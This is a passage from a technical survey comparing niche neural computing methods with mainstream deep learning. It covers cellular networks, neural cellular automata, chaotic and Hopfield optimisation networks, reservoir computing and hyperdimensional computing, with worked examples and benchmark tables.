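If *A* is zero, the cell settles at *x* = Σ*Bu* + *z* and then applies its output function. One filter of a convolutional network does the same computation. These networks are the standard mainstream design for images, and they apply the same small table of weights at every position. Zarándy and colleagues therefore call them a simplified, large-scale digital version of multilayer cellular networks. This description is mathematically fair but historically misleading. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a convolutional network by 1980, and the first ones trained by backpropagation, in 1989, did not come out of Chua and Yang's circuits. The abbreviation "CNN" adds to the confusion because it means "cellular neural network" in the older literature on circuits and "convolutional neural network" almost everywhere else. Xu writes "CeNN" for the cellular kind.

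The important difference between cellular and convolutional networks was learning. Engineers designed cellular templates by hand, as Chua and Yang did, or searched for them. Xu used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with many random candidate templates and moves each one partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. This can work for the tens to hundreds of numbers in a cellular program, but it is hopeless for the millions in a convolutional network, where backpropagation gives the direction of improvement for every weight at once. Someone programming a Universal Machine also had to decide which features to extract and in what order, while a deep convolutional network learns both during training.

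Moving cellular networks to digital chips solved the problems of image size and precision, but it made the feedback computationally demanding because a digital chip has to imitate continuous time in small steps. Xu counts 39 operations per pixel per step, or 8.1 billion operations for 100 steps on a 1,920 × 1,080 image. A single 3 × 3 convolution of that image takes about 35 million, so the feedback would have to be more useful than 200 learned filters to justify the computation.

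By the late 2010s, cellular researchers were running convolutional networks on designs for their own hardware. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they projected that an analogue chip would use 1.77 microjoules per digit, against 1,082 for an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU. The comparison was far from matched, because the analogue chip would misread 5% of the digits and the GPU system misread 0.21%. The projected time per digit was 634 microseconds for the analogue chip and 7.3 for the GPU system, so the speed advantage had reversed. The energy saving might still hold in a fairer test.

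### Neural cellular automata

In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google revived interest in cellular wiring by combining it with backpropagation. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update in discrete steps by the same local rule. The designer normally writes this rule, but in a neural cellular automaton the rule is a small trained neural network.

In the 2020 experiment, each cell held 16 numbers, four of them for its colour and transparency. At every step, three fixed 3 × 3 filters collected information from the cell and its neighbours, producing 48 numbers, and a network with about 8,000 weights turned these into a change to the cell. Each cell skipped a random half of its updates, so the rule could not depend on all cells updating together. Each training run started with a single live cell and applied the rule for 64 to 96 steps. The researchers then compared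 the resulting picture with a target, such as a lizard, and passed the error back through all the steps. The trained rule grew the lizard from one cell, and when the researchers also trained it on damaged pictures, it regrew missing parts.

A neural cellular automaton is a small convolutional network that reuses the same weights at every step. It departs much less from mainstream deep learning than Chua and Yang's circuits did, and it needs no special hardware. Its main benefit is its small size. In 2023, John Kalkhof and colleagues used one to outline organs in medical scans. It was about 500 times smaller than U-Net, a standard network, and its outlines overlapped the correct ones slightly more. It also ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. U-Net was eight years old by then, so the result is better evidence that these networks suit small devices than that they are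 more accurate in general.

Two results from 2025 show how far the approach has got on reasoning. Google researchers replaced the small network with logic gates, which they made smooth during training so that backpropagation could adjust them, and then fixed as ordinary gates. After training on all 512 possible 3 × 3 patterns, the circuit reproduced Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, without error. A project called ARC-NCA applied neural cellular automata to ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few solved examples, and trained a new automaton on each puzzle's examples. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the cost, but GPT-4.5 solved only about a tenth of such puzzles, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 76% in December 2024. Puzzles on small grids also suit a cellular network unusually well.

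Cellular networks belong in the niche-use class. Companies used cellular-network chips for inspection, and researchers outside the founding groups use neural cellular automata for compact image models. No known frontier model uses cellular networks or neural cellular automata. This classification is harder to justify for 2026 than for 2010, because commercial use has shrunk and much of what remains is research.

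### The travelling salesman

Cellular networks settle because their energy can only fall, and a falling energy can also solve a problem, if the lowest energy corresponds to the best solution. John Hopfield and David Tank had tried this in 1985 on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For *n* cities they used *n*² neurons. Neuron *V*ₓᵢ is near 1 if city *x* comes at position *i* in the tour and near 0 otherwise. The energy was

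$$E = \frac{a}{2}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}V_{xi}V_{xj} + \frac{b}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{x}\sum_{y\ne x}V_{xi}V_{yi} + \frac{c}{2}\Big(\sum_{x,i}V_{xi}-n\Big)^2 + \frac{d}{2}\sum_{x}\sum_{y\ne x}\sum_{i}D_{xy}V_{xi}\left(V_{y,i+1}+V_{y,i-1}\right)$$

The terms penalise, in order, a city that appears twice, two cities at the same position, a wrong total number of visits, and distance, where *D* is the distance between two cities. Hopfield and Tank reported that a simulated network of 100 neurons found a valid tour of ten cities in 16 of 20 runs, and that about half of all runs ended in one of the two shortest tours. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours, so this looked impressive for a circuit that simply settled into a stable state.

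In 1988 Gregory Wilson and Stuart Pawley tried to reproduce Hopfield and Tank's ten-city result and could not. Only about 15% of their runs ended in a valid tour, and those tours were on average only slightly better than random ones. The network's four constants are hard to balance, because strong penalties produce valid tours of any length, while a strong distance term produces short paths that aren't tours. Later theoretical work showed how to choose the constants so that the network reliably ends in a valid tour, but the tours still tended to be longer than those from ordinary methods. The ten-city problem was also a weak test, since a computer can check all 181,440 tours in a fraction of a second.

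### Adding chaos, then removing it

A network that only moves downhill stops in the first valley it reaches. Chaos is one way to keep it moving. Kazuyuki Aihara and colleagues proposed a chaotic neuron in 1990, partly because real nerve cells under rhythmic stimulation can respond chaotically. Its internal state *y* changes in steps:

$$y(t+1) = k\,y(t) - \alpha\,f(y(t)) + a$$

Here *k* sets how much of the old state remains, *a* is a steady input, and *f* rises steeply from 0 to 1 as *y* passes zero. The middle term makes it harder for the neuron to fire again just after it has fired. With *k* = 0.5, α = 1, *a* = 0.5 and a sharp jump for *f*, a neuron starting at 0.2 goes to −0.4, 0.3, −0.35 and 0.325, so it fires at every other step. With a smooth *f*, some settings make the sequence chaotic, so two neurons that start almost identically soon behave differently.

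A chaotic network keeps exploring without settling on a solution. In 1995, Luonan Chen and Aihara addressed this by adapting simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse as a "temperature" falls. They kept Hopfield and Tank's energy function but gave each neuron a strong inhibitory link to itself, which produces chaos, and weakened that link by a fixed proportion at every step. The network searched chaotically at first and later settled like an ordinary Hopfield network. It reliably found the shortest tour of ten cities, and they also applied it to 48 cities and to a maintenance schedule for power stations.

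This was a clear improvement on Hopfield and Tank, but it could not compete with the solvers of the time. George Dantzig and colleagues had found the provably shortest tour of 49 cities in 1954, largely by hand, and in 1994 a team including David Applegate and William Cook did so for 7,397. A network with *n*² neurons for *n* cities would need almost 55 million neurons for that problem, and it still would not prove that its tour was the shortest.

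Mikio Hasegawa, Tohru Ikeguchi and Aihara got around the size problem by using one chaotic neuron per city to decide which changes an ordinary tour-improving method should try next. By 2002 they had applied this to 85,900 cities, with better results than several comparable search methods. The ordinary method does most of the optimization. The neurons mainly stop it from undoing recent changes, which a simple list of forbidden moves also does.

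Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues tried using cellular networks for optimisation. They took a grid of cells in which each pair of neighbours should either match or differ, and looked for the pattern that breaks the fewest of these constraints. They added random input images as noise and reduced the noise in steps, much as simulated annealing lowers a temperature. From the speed of existing chips, they estimated that cellular hardware would be faster than simulated annealing on a Pentium 4 for grids of 10 × 10 or larger. But they had to simulate the method, because it needs a separate *A* template for every cell and the chips allowed only *z* to vary between cells.

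The comparison also used a weak baseline. One pass of their method takes 100 steps, or a tenth of a second at the speed they assumed. An exact method can go through a 10 × 10 grid cell by cell and keep the best result for each of the 2,048 possible patterns of the last eleven cells. That takes about 400,000 simple updates, or a few milliseconds on the same Pentium. The exact method becomes much slower as grids get wider, so the cellular chip might have been faster on wide grids, but the simulations stopped at a width of about 12.

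### The edge of chaos

Around 1990 Christopher Langton suggested that cellular automata compute best at the boundary between order, where activity dies out or repeats, and chaos, where small differences spread everywhere. He sorted rules by λ, the share of entries in the rule table that lead to an active state. In 1988 Norman Packard had used simulated selection to evolve rules for deciding whether more than half the cells in a row had started active, and he reported that the evolved rules gathered near this boundary.

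When Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993, their best rules gathered near λ = ½, away from the values Packard had reported. This is to be expected, because swapping active and inactive cells at the start should swap the answer, so a good rule has to treat the two states about equally. The general idea might still have merit, but the experiment no longer supported it.

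A more modest version does hold in mainstream deep learning, as a condition on how training starts. Consider a deep network with random initial weights, whose neurons output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of the weights multiplied by the number of inputs per neuron. From one layer to the next, the average squared difference between two similar signals changes by a factor of

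$$\chi = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

If χ is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the squared difference remains after 50 layers, and the inputs become hard to distinguish. If χ is 1.1, the squared difference grows about 117-fold. The error signals in backpropagation shrink or grow in the same way. Training very deep plain networks works best when χ is close to 1, which means σ² = 2. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed that setting in 2015 to preserve the size of signals, without reference to chaos. Physicists and machine-learning researchers then connected such settings to the order–chaos boundary, and in 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues used the theory to train a plain convolutional network of 10,000 layers. Reservoir computing also uses networks tuned near this boundary.

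Chaotic neural networks belong in the no-lasting-use class. Researchers still publish on them, often for optimisation or image encryption, but no known frontier model contains them and nobody outside the field appears to depend on them. The initial weights of today's networks are not a case of absorption, though an advocate could claim they are, because those weights do not derive from Aihara's neuron and the trained networks are not designed to be chaotic.

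Hopfield's work has a better claim to influence through a different network, which stores memories. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of a modernised version of that network has the same form as attention in a transformer. But transformers had been built around attention since 2017, so the finding explains a mainstream component and did not lead to it.

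## Reservoir computing

Reservoir computing also lets a network compute by evolving over time, but it adds a trained output that turns the network's activity into an answer. The network, called the reservoir, is recurrent, meaning that its neurons feed their activity back into one another from one time step to the next. The connections inside the reservoir are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights from the reservoir to the output.

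Around 2000, reservoir computing offered a possible way around the difficulty of training recurrent networks. These networks can carry information about past inputs in their state, but training all their weights requires running backpropagation through every time step. The usual methods converged slowly and often ended in poor solutions, so engineers rarely used them.

### Echo states and the trained readout

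Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, called his version an echo state network. At each step it computes

$$x(n+1) = \tanh\left(W_{in}\,u(n+1) + W\,x(n)\right), \qquad y(n) = W_{out}\,x(n)$$

Here *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and *x* is the state, a list of all the neurons' activities. The function tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The matrices *W*ᵢₙ and *W* are random and fixed.

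A reservoir is useful only if its state depends on the input it has received and not on its starting state. Jaeger called this the echo state property, and it means that two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same input must end up in the same state. The property holds whenever the largest singular value of *W*, the most by which *W* can lengthen any vector, is below 1, because the gap between the copies then shrinks at every step. It fails if the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of *W*, is above 1 and the input can stay at zero. Between these limits there is no simple test, but every network with a spectral radius below 1 that Jaeger tried had the property. Engineers therefore draw *W* at random and rescale it, often to a spectral radius just below 1, near the edge of chaos, where the effect of past input fades slowly.

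Training starts by running the reservoir on an input for which the right output is known. The engineer discards the first steps, stacks the remaining states as the columns of a matrix *X* and the desired outputs as the columns of *Y*, and computes

$$W_{out} = Y X^{T}\left(X X^{T} + \eta I\right)^{-1}$$

This is linear regression, with a small constant η that keeps the weights from growing too large (*I* is the identity matrix). Training does not require propagating an error signal back through the reservoir.

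Two neurons are enough for an example by hand, if we leave out the tanh and set η to zero. Both receive the input unchanged. The first keeps half of its previous activity and the second keeps minus half:

$$x_1(n) = \tfrac12 x_1(n-1) + u(n), \qquad x_2(n) = -\tfrac12 x_2(n-1) + u(n)$$

Suppose the target output is the previous input, *u*(*n*−1). The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals *u*(*n*−1) + ¼*u*(*n*−3) + …, which is close to the target. For a long series of independent random inputs with variance 1, the average square of each activity is 4/3, the average product of the two activities is 4/5, and their average products with the target are ½ and −½. The regression then gives weights of 0.9375 and −0.9375, and the output explains 93.75% of the target's variance.

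Repeating the calculation for other delays shows how little the network can hold. The best output weights recover 93.75% of the current input, 5.9% each of the inputs two and three steps back, and 0.4% of the input four steps back. Over all delays, the shares add up to exactly 2, the number of neurons. Jaeger later proved that with independent inputs the total cannot exceed the number of neurons, whatever the random weights are.

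His own demonstration used 100 neurons, each connected to about 5% of the others. The input was a sine wave and the target was half its seventh power. After a regression on 200 time steps, the mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The target depended only on the current input and the data had no noise, so the test showed how precise the regression could be but provided little evidence about the network's memory.

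Maass, Natschläger and Markram arrived at the same idea from neuroscience in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002). They proposed the liquid state machine, a network of spiking neurons, as a model of how small circuits in the brain's cortex compute. An input disturbs the circuit like a stone dropped in water, and readout neurons learn to extract information from the resulting activity. Unlike Hopfield's networks and Chua and Yang's, the circuit doesn't have to settle into a stable state.

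### Forecasting chaotic systems

The method became famous through a paper in *Science*, *Harnessing nonlinearity* (Jaeger and Haas, 2004). Jaeger and Haas tested a reservoir of 1,000 neurons on a standard forecasting benchmark, the chaotic series generated by the Mackey–Glass equation. They drove the reservoir with 3,000 steps of the series and fitted the output weights on the last 2,000. Then they disconnected the true series and let the network run on its own output. After 84 steps, its error was 700 times smaller than that of the best earlier method, and a refined training procedure raised the factor to 2,400. The forecast visibly diverged from the true series only after about 1,300 steps.

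Some of that margin came from the conditions of the test. The data came from a simulation with hardly any numerical error, and earlier recurrent networks typically had 5 to 30 neurons. The same paper contains a fairer comparison, on restoring a radio signal distorted in transmission. The reservoir and three standard filters each had 47 adjustable weights and trained on 5,000 symbols. When there was little noise, the reservoir made about a hundred times fewer errors than the filters. Jaeger and Haas proposed their networks for all the basic tasks of signal processing and control.

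Chaos that extends over space is harder to forecast because a single reservoir would have to be enormous. In *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018) gave each short stretch of space its own reservoir, which also received the values next to that stretch, so a larger system needs more reservoirs but not larger ones. They used this method to forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts among other things, purely from past observations.

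Four of the five members of that team later helped write *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vlachas, Pathak and colleagues, 2019), which compares reservoirs with two fully trained recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Gates in these designs control how much of the old state the network keeps. All models got an extensive search for good settings and the same data from Lorenz-96, a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables around a circle of latitude, driven by a constant called the forcing. In half of the tests, the models received only the 35 strongest components of the system. The table shows how long the best forecasts stayed useful, measured in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

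| Forcing | What the model sees | Reservoir | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All 40 components | 2.31 | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 35 components | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | All 40 components | 2.35 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 35 components | 0.60 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

When a model's input includes every component of the system, the present state determines the next one, so the model needs no memory. The reservoir then only has to supply many random nonlinear functions for the regression to combine. When five components are missing, a model has to infer them from earlier values. Those five carry about 2% of the system's energy, yet hiding them shortened the reservoir's forecasts by about three quarters and the GRU's by about a quarter. The trained networks outperformed the reservoirs in these tests, even when the reservoirs used ten times as much computer memory.

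With space divided into stretches, a reservoir needed 6,000 to 12,000 neurons per stretch to match an LSTM with 100 on Lorenz-96. But on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, reservoirs of 3,000 neurons beat the LSTM after much less training, forecasting accurately for 4.8 Lyapunov times compared with about 4.

Later work suggests that the random network was not essential to these successes. *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?* (2020) showed that a linear reservoir is equivalent to vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts the next values as a weighted sum of past ones. In *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2021), Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues used a nonlinear form of that method and dropped the random matrices. Their method takes the current and a few past measurements, adds products of those values, and runs a regression on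 the result. Three variables at two moments give 6 values, 21 products of pairs and a constant, or 28 numbers. This did very well on the standard tests of reservoir computing, with even less training data and time than a reservoir needs.

The approach needs very little compute and data where it fits. *Learning Spatiotemporal Chaos Using Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2022) reports training 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than other machine-learning methods, on about a hundredth of the data. But the list of products grows with the square of the number of variables. For 512 grid points at two moments it would have 524,800 entries, and *Model-Free Prediction of Chaotic Systems Using High Efficient Next-generation Reservoir Computing* (2021) identifies this growth as the obstacle for very large systems. The Lorenz equations, a favourite test, contain nothing more complicated than products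 of two variables, so the method suits them unusually well, but nobody has a short formula of that kind for predicting the next word of a text.

### Speech and language

In 2010, Fabian Triefenbach and colleagues stacked large reservoirs to recognise the elementary sounds of continuous speech and reported results on a par with the leading systems. Within a few years, deep networks trained by backpropagation took over speech recognition. The survey *Reservoir Computing* (2025) also describes work by Xavier Hinaut, who used random reservoirs to model how people learn to understand and produce sentences. That research is closer to neuroscience and robotics than to building a general language model.

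*Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) compared reservoirs with small transformers at predicting the next character of Shakespeare's works from the previous 32. Each model had up to about 155,000 trained weights. The transformer reached a perplexity of 5.3 per character and the plain reservoir 7.5. A third model, in which a small trained network computes new output weights from the reservoir's state at every step, reached 5.6. Much of its improvement over the plain reservoir therefore comes from training more of the system.

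The comparison's setup favored the reservoirs. Its 32-character window, about six words, was too short to test long memory. It also matched the models on trained weights alone, which left out the reservoirs' fixed weights. The largest plain reservoir had 2,600 neurons, with up to 6.8 million random connections between them.

Researchers have since used reservoir components in larger language models. In *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) started from a recurrent model with 374 million weights, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and replaced some of its matrices with random ones shared by all layers. The smallest version had 19% fewer weights and trained 9.9% faster, but its perplexity was 23.4, compared with 20.0 for the original. Only 4 million of its 303 million weights were fixed, so nearly all of the model was still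 trained conventionally. They did not train an ordinary model with 303 million weights, so it's hard to say whether the reservoir worked better than simply making the model smaller.

*Echo State Transformer* (Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut, 2025) uses several small reservoirs as a fixed-size memory that trained attention reads from. On a benchmark of 69 time-series tasks, it came first of 12 models in classification and, by a hundredth of a point, in anomaly detection. It came last of 13 in long-term forecasting. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) adds a fixed reservoir to the attention of an already trained transformer, so that some state carries over from one pass to the next.

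The clearest evidence on what plain reservoirs lack comes from researchers who work on them. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) tested an echo state network and six trained architectures on 14 artificial tasks, with equal numbers of trained weights. The reservoir was best at forecasting chaos and did well on a tiny language task, working out which object has which colour and position. With 1,000 trained weights, it got 1% of the easier version wrong, while a transformer of the kind used for language models got 61% wrong.

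On harder tasks the transformer overtook the reservoir. In "selective copy", a model has to remember only the marked symbols in a sequence and repeat them at the end. On the medium difficulty, the reservoir's best error rate was 70%, while the transformer made no errors. On sorting, the error rates were 71% and zero. The reservoir was not tested with the largest budget, 100,000 weights, because finding good settings for it would have taken too much computation. But even when both models had 10,000 weights, the reservoir got 64% wrong on a task that requires spotting a repeated sequence and continuing it, while the transformer made no errors.

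### Why a random state stalls

A gated network can learn to keep a marked symbol in its state, whereas a reservoir mixes all symbols into the same state, where they fade at randomly set rates. The output weights can only recombine what is left. In the two-neuron example, no choice of output weights recovers more than 0.4% of the input from four steps back, even if only that input matters.

Mathematicians have proved that reservoirs can approximate any process with fading memory, in which inputs matter less the older they are. Language doesn't fit this description, because a character's name on the first page of a novel can determine who a pronoun refers to on the last.

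Making the reservoir larger adds memory only slowly. If Jaeger's limit is a fair guide, recalling 32 characters at 16 numbers each, as in Köster and Uchida's experiment, takes at least 512 neurons, and recalling 128,000 tokens at 1,000 numbers each would take at least 128 million. Real text is redundant, so a model needn't recall all of it, but a random state cannot learn what to drop. Computation grows much faster than memory, because doubling the number of neurons makes the matrix inversion in the regression about eight times as much work. Each neuron also needs an output weight for every possible next symbol. A reservoir of 2,600 neurons needs about 153,000 output weights for Shakespeare's 59 characters and would need 130 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

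Mamba, a recurrent model that trains its state updates, also solved selective copy without error at the medium difficulty, so recurrence itself is not the obstacle.

### Cheap training and physical reservoirs

Advocates can fairly reply that training speed matters as well as accuracy. Jaeger and Haas could train a network in seconds or minutes, and Vlachas and colleagues confirmed that reservoirs train far faster than LSTMs when they see the whole system. But much of this advantage disappears on language. Köster and Uchida replaced the closed-form regression, which takes too much computation on large datasets, with step-by-step training of the output weights by backpropagation. Low training costs also do little for a company that trains a model once and then runs it for millions of users.

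The better argument for reservoir computing is that almost any physical system can serve as the reservoir, because training leaves the reservoir unchanged. The system only has to respond to inputs in a complicated way, with the effect of each input gradually fading. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used waves in a bucket of water to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one". In 2014 Kristof Vandoorne and colleagues built a reservoir on a silicon chip, where light travelled through 16 points. It recognised patterns in data arriving at up to 12.5 billion bits a second, and the reservoir itself consumed no power. Other groups have used conducting polymers and quantum systems.

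An optical reservoir is attractive for a fast optical signal that needs a simple decision. Language would need far more than 16 points, and electronics would still have to read them and compute the output. Köster and Uchida found their reservoirs orders of magnitude faster than transformers, but their timings leave out the reservoir itself because they assume an optical chip would run it almost instantly. Nobody has built such a chip for their model. The chip would not remove the memory limit either, because that limit depends on the number of neurons, not their speed.

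Reservoir computing belongs in the niche-use class. Physicists outside the founding groups use it to forecast chaotic systems and to estimate from data alone how chaotic a system is, and neuroscientists use it to model the cortex. The case is weaker than the one for spiking sensors because it rests more on scientists' use than on commercial products. No known frontier model contains a reservoir. A model with a few frozen random matrices, like the one Shiratsuchi and colleagues built, would still get nearly all of its ability from weights trained with backpropagation.

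## Hyperdimensional computing

Hyperdimensional computing represents each item, such as a letter, a person or a sentence, as a vector with thousands of components, and combines these vectors with simple arithmetic. As in a reservoir, the starting numbers are random and training usually doesn't change them. But here an engineer gives each vector a meaning, and anyone with the original vectors can recover the parts of a combination. The field is also called vector symbolic architectures, because its founders wanted vectors to do the work of symbolic AI, which stores explicit facts such as "colour: red".

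Adding vectors together is not enough for that. The sum of the vectors for red, circle, blue and triangle is the same whether the circle is red or blue. The system needs an operation that ties each colour to its shape. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying every component of one vector by every component of the other, which turns two vectors of length *n* into *n*² numbers, and into more at every further level of nesting. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compressed the product back to *n* numbers with an operation called circular convolution:

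$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\,x_{j-k}$$

The subscripts wrap around, so −1 means the last component. Given *t* and *c*, a similar operation returns a noisy copy of *x*. Because *t* has the same length as *c* and *x*, it can go into another combination, so a single vector can hold a sentence that contains another sentence.

### Three operations on random vectors

In *Hyperdimensional Computing*, Kanerva (2009) explained the same idea with strings of 10,000 random bits. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the similarity of two vectors is the average product of their corresponding components. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. Two random vectors agree in about half their components, so their similarity is typically within 0.01 of 0, and the chance that it exceeds 0.06 is less than one in a billion. An engineer can therefore draw a random vector for each new concept and safely assume that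 it resembles none of the earlier ones.

Three operations build structures from these vectors:

- **Binding** multiplies two vectors component by component. The result resembles neither input, but multiplying it by one of them returns the other, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1.
- **Bundling** adds several vectors and keeps only the sign of each total, which amounts to a majority vote in every component. The result resembles all of its inputs.
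- **Permutation** shuffles the components in a fixed way. It marks order, which binding and bundling ignore.

### A record worked by hand

One of Kanerva's examples is a record of a person with three roles, name (*X*), sex (*Y*) and year of birth (*Z*), and three fillers, Mary Myrtle (*A*), female (*B*) and 1966 (*C*). The record binds each role to its filler and bundles the three pairs:

$$H = \mathrm{sgn}\left(X\odot A + Y\odot B + Z\odot C\right)$$

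The first step in looking up the name is to multiply *H* by *X*. If *X* is −1 and *A* is 1 in some component, their product is −1. If the other two pairs give −1 and 1 there, the majority vote is −1, and multiplying it by *X* gives 1, the correct value of *A*. The result is wrong only when both other pairs have the opposite sign to the first, which happens in a quarter of the components. So *X* ⊙ *H* matches *A* in 75% of components, a similarity of 0.5, while its similarity to any unrelated vector is near 0. Comparing *X* ⊙ *H* with a list of all known vectors, which Plate and Kanerva call a clean-up memory, therefore gives Mary Myrtle with practically no chance of error.

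Each further pair adds noise. For an odd number of pairs, 2*k* + 1, the similarity of the answer to the right filler is

$$s = \frac{1}{2^{2k}}\binom{2k}{k}$$

| Pairs in the record | Components that match | Similarity to the right filler |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.38 |
| 11 | 62% | 0.25 |
| 101 | 54% | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 51% | 0.025 |

If the clean-up memory holds 1,000 fillers, the best wrong one typically reaches about 0.032 by luck. A record with 101 pairs is still safe, but one with 1,001 usually returns a wrong answer. Longer vectors help, because chance similarities shrink with the square root of the length. For his own version, Plate estimated that storing *k* pairs takes about

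$$n = 4.5\,(k+0.7)\,\ln\frac{m}{30\,q^4}$$

components, where *m* is the number of candidate items and *q* the acceptable chance of an error. With 1,024 items and a 1% chance, three pairs need about 370 components and ten pairs about 1,060.

Nesting also adds noise. Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as a 512-component vector. When he queried it for the eater, Mark scored 0.62 and John 0.47. John scored high because Plate had built all the people from shared features. With "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", a direct query for the eater gave Mark only 0.27 and Paul 0.23. Extracting the inner sentence first and cleaning it up avoids most of this loss, but takes an extra step. Plate recommended the method for small, cohesive chunks and advised against using it for long unstructured lists.

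The algebra also supports simple analogies, with no training on the task. Kanerva built one record for the United States, with its name and the dollar, and one for Mexico, with its name and the peso. Multiplying the two records and the vector for the dollar gives a sum of four terms of equal size. One is the peso and the other three resemble nothing in memory, so the answer to "what is the dollar of Mexico?" has a similarity of 0.5 to the peso.

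### A classifier that trains in one pass

The most common application today is classification. To recognise handwritten digits, an engineer draws a random vector for each pixel position and each shade of grey. An image becomes a bundle of 784 pairs, each binding a pixel position to the shade there. Bundling the vectors of all training images that show a 7 gives a class vector for 7, and a new image gets the label of the most similar class vector. The method uses each training image once and needs no backpropagation.

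If the bundles are not rounded, the similarity this classifier computes between an image and a class vector is, apart from noise, a count of how often training images of that class had the same shade at the same position. Each pixel adds to the count separately, so a combination of pixels contributes only the sum of what each would add alone. A stroke moved two pixels to the left is compared with a different set of counts.

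*Understanding Hyperdimensional Computing for Parallel Single-Pass Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the low accuracy of hyperdimensional classifiers partly to bundling too many vectors into one. The MNIST training set, for example, has about 6,000 images per digit. If the vectors for those images were unrelated, each would have a similarity of about 0.01 to its class vector, no more than two random vectors with 10,000 components would have by chance. The class vector therefore preserves only what the images have in common.

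Yu and colleagues also proved that some sets of similarities between vectors of 1s and −1s are impossible, however many components the vectors have. With three such vectors, at least two agree in any component, so the three pairwise products there add up to 3 or −1. The three similarities therefore can't average less than −1/3, which means they can't all be −1/2.

This limits what the method can learn. Suppose there are three inputs and three labels, and each input comes with its own label 45% of the time and with each of the others about 27% of the time. Counting how often each input occurs with each label would be enough to find the best answers. But in a bundled class vector, the two inputs that belong to other labels have 55% of the votes, so they outvote the right input in every component where they agree. Every class vector ends up as the same majority vote of the three inputs, and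 the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. The proof covers vectors with two possible values per component and classes formed by bundling. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest using components with more possible values, or training class vectors by gradient descent, which gives up part of what made the method different.

### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Training improves hyperdimensional classifiers, but not enough to match deep networks. In *THDC*, Dejonghe and Leroux (2026) trained both the starting vectors and the class vectors by backpropagation. Their classifier got 48.5% right on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, which is about 20 points more than the untrained kind. The best conventional networks get more than 99%, and Dejonghe and Leroux say their result is not competitive with deep networks.

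Results are better on small datasets where experts already know how to measure similarity. *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods* (Zhao, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) starts from a kernel, a hand-designed function that scores how similar two items are. Its method, NysHD, scores each item against a few hundred examples, multiplies the scores by a fixed, partly random matrix, and keeps only the signs of the result. The similarity between two of these vectors approximates the kernel's score. The older method in the table encodes short runs of letters by permuting and binding the letters' vectors, then bundles the results. The table gives accuracy and training time.

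| Task | Older hypervectors | NysHD | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences | 96%, 13 s | 98%, 19 s | 96%, 2,003 s |
| Text messages | 97%, 43 s | 97%, 34 s | 99%, 2,846 s |
| DNA promoters | 52%, 1 s | 89%, 1 s | 82%, 6 s |
| DNA splice sites | 43%, 25 s | 72%, 21 s | 92%, 142 s |

The time savings are large, especially since most of the language models needed a GPU and the other methods ran on an ordinary processor. But the comparison models were small and old, and one was BERT, from 2018. NysHD's margin over the older method comes from the kernel, which would also work without hypervectors. NysHD also makes twenty more passes over the training data to correct its class vectors, so it isn't a one-pass method. On eight sets of graphs, mostly molecules, NysHD averaged 75% and a conventional graph network averaged 79%.

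### Few examples, faulty chips, low energy, transparency

*Spiking Hyperdimensional Network* (2021) lists learning from one or a few examples as a key advantage of hyperdimensional computing, along with lower energy use than convolutional networks on embedded processors. The DNA promoter result fits the claim about learning from few examples, because that task had only 84 training sequences. But it also had only 22 test sequences, so the seven-point lead over the language model amounts to one or two sequences per run.

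The argument that hyperdimensional computing tolerates hardware faults is mathematical. If a third of the bits in a 10,000-bit vector flip at random, the vector differs from the original in only 3,333 places, but from an unrelated vector in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The same error rate would corrupt an ordinary 32-bit number. But bit flips, like bundling, reduce the margin between right and wrong answers. Flipping a third of the bits cuts every similarity to a third, so the right answer's similarity in a record with 101 pairs falls from 0.08 to 0.027, below that of the best wrong answer among 1,000. A classifier with thin margins between its classes would have a similar problem.

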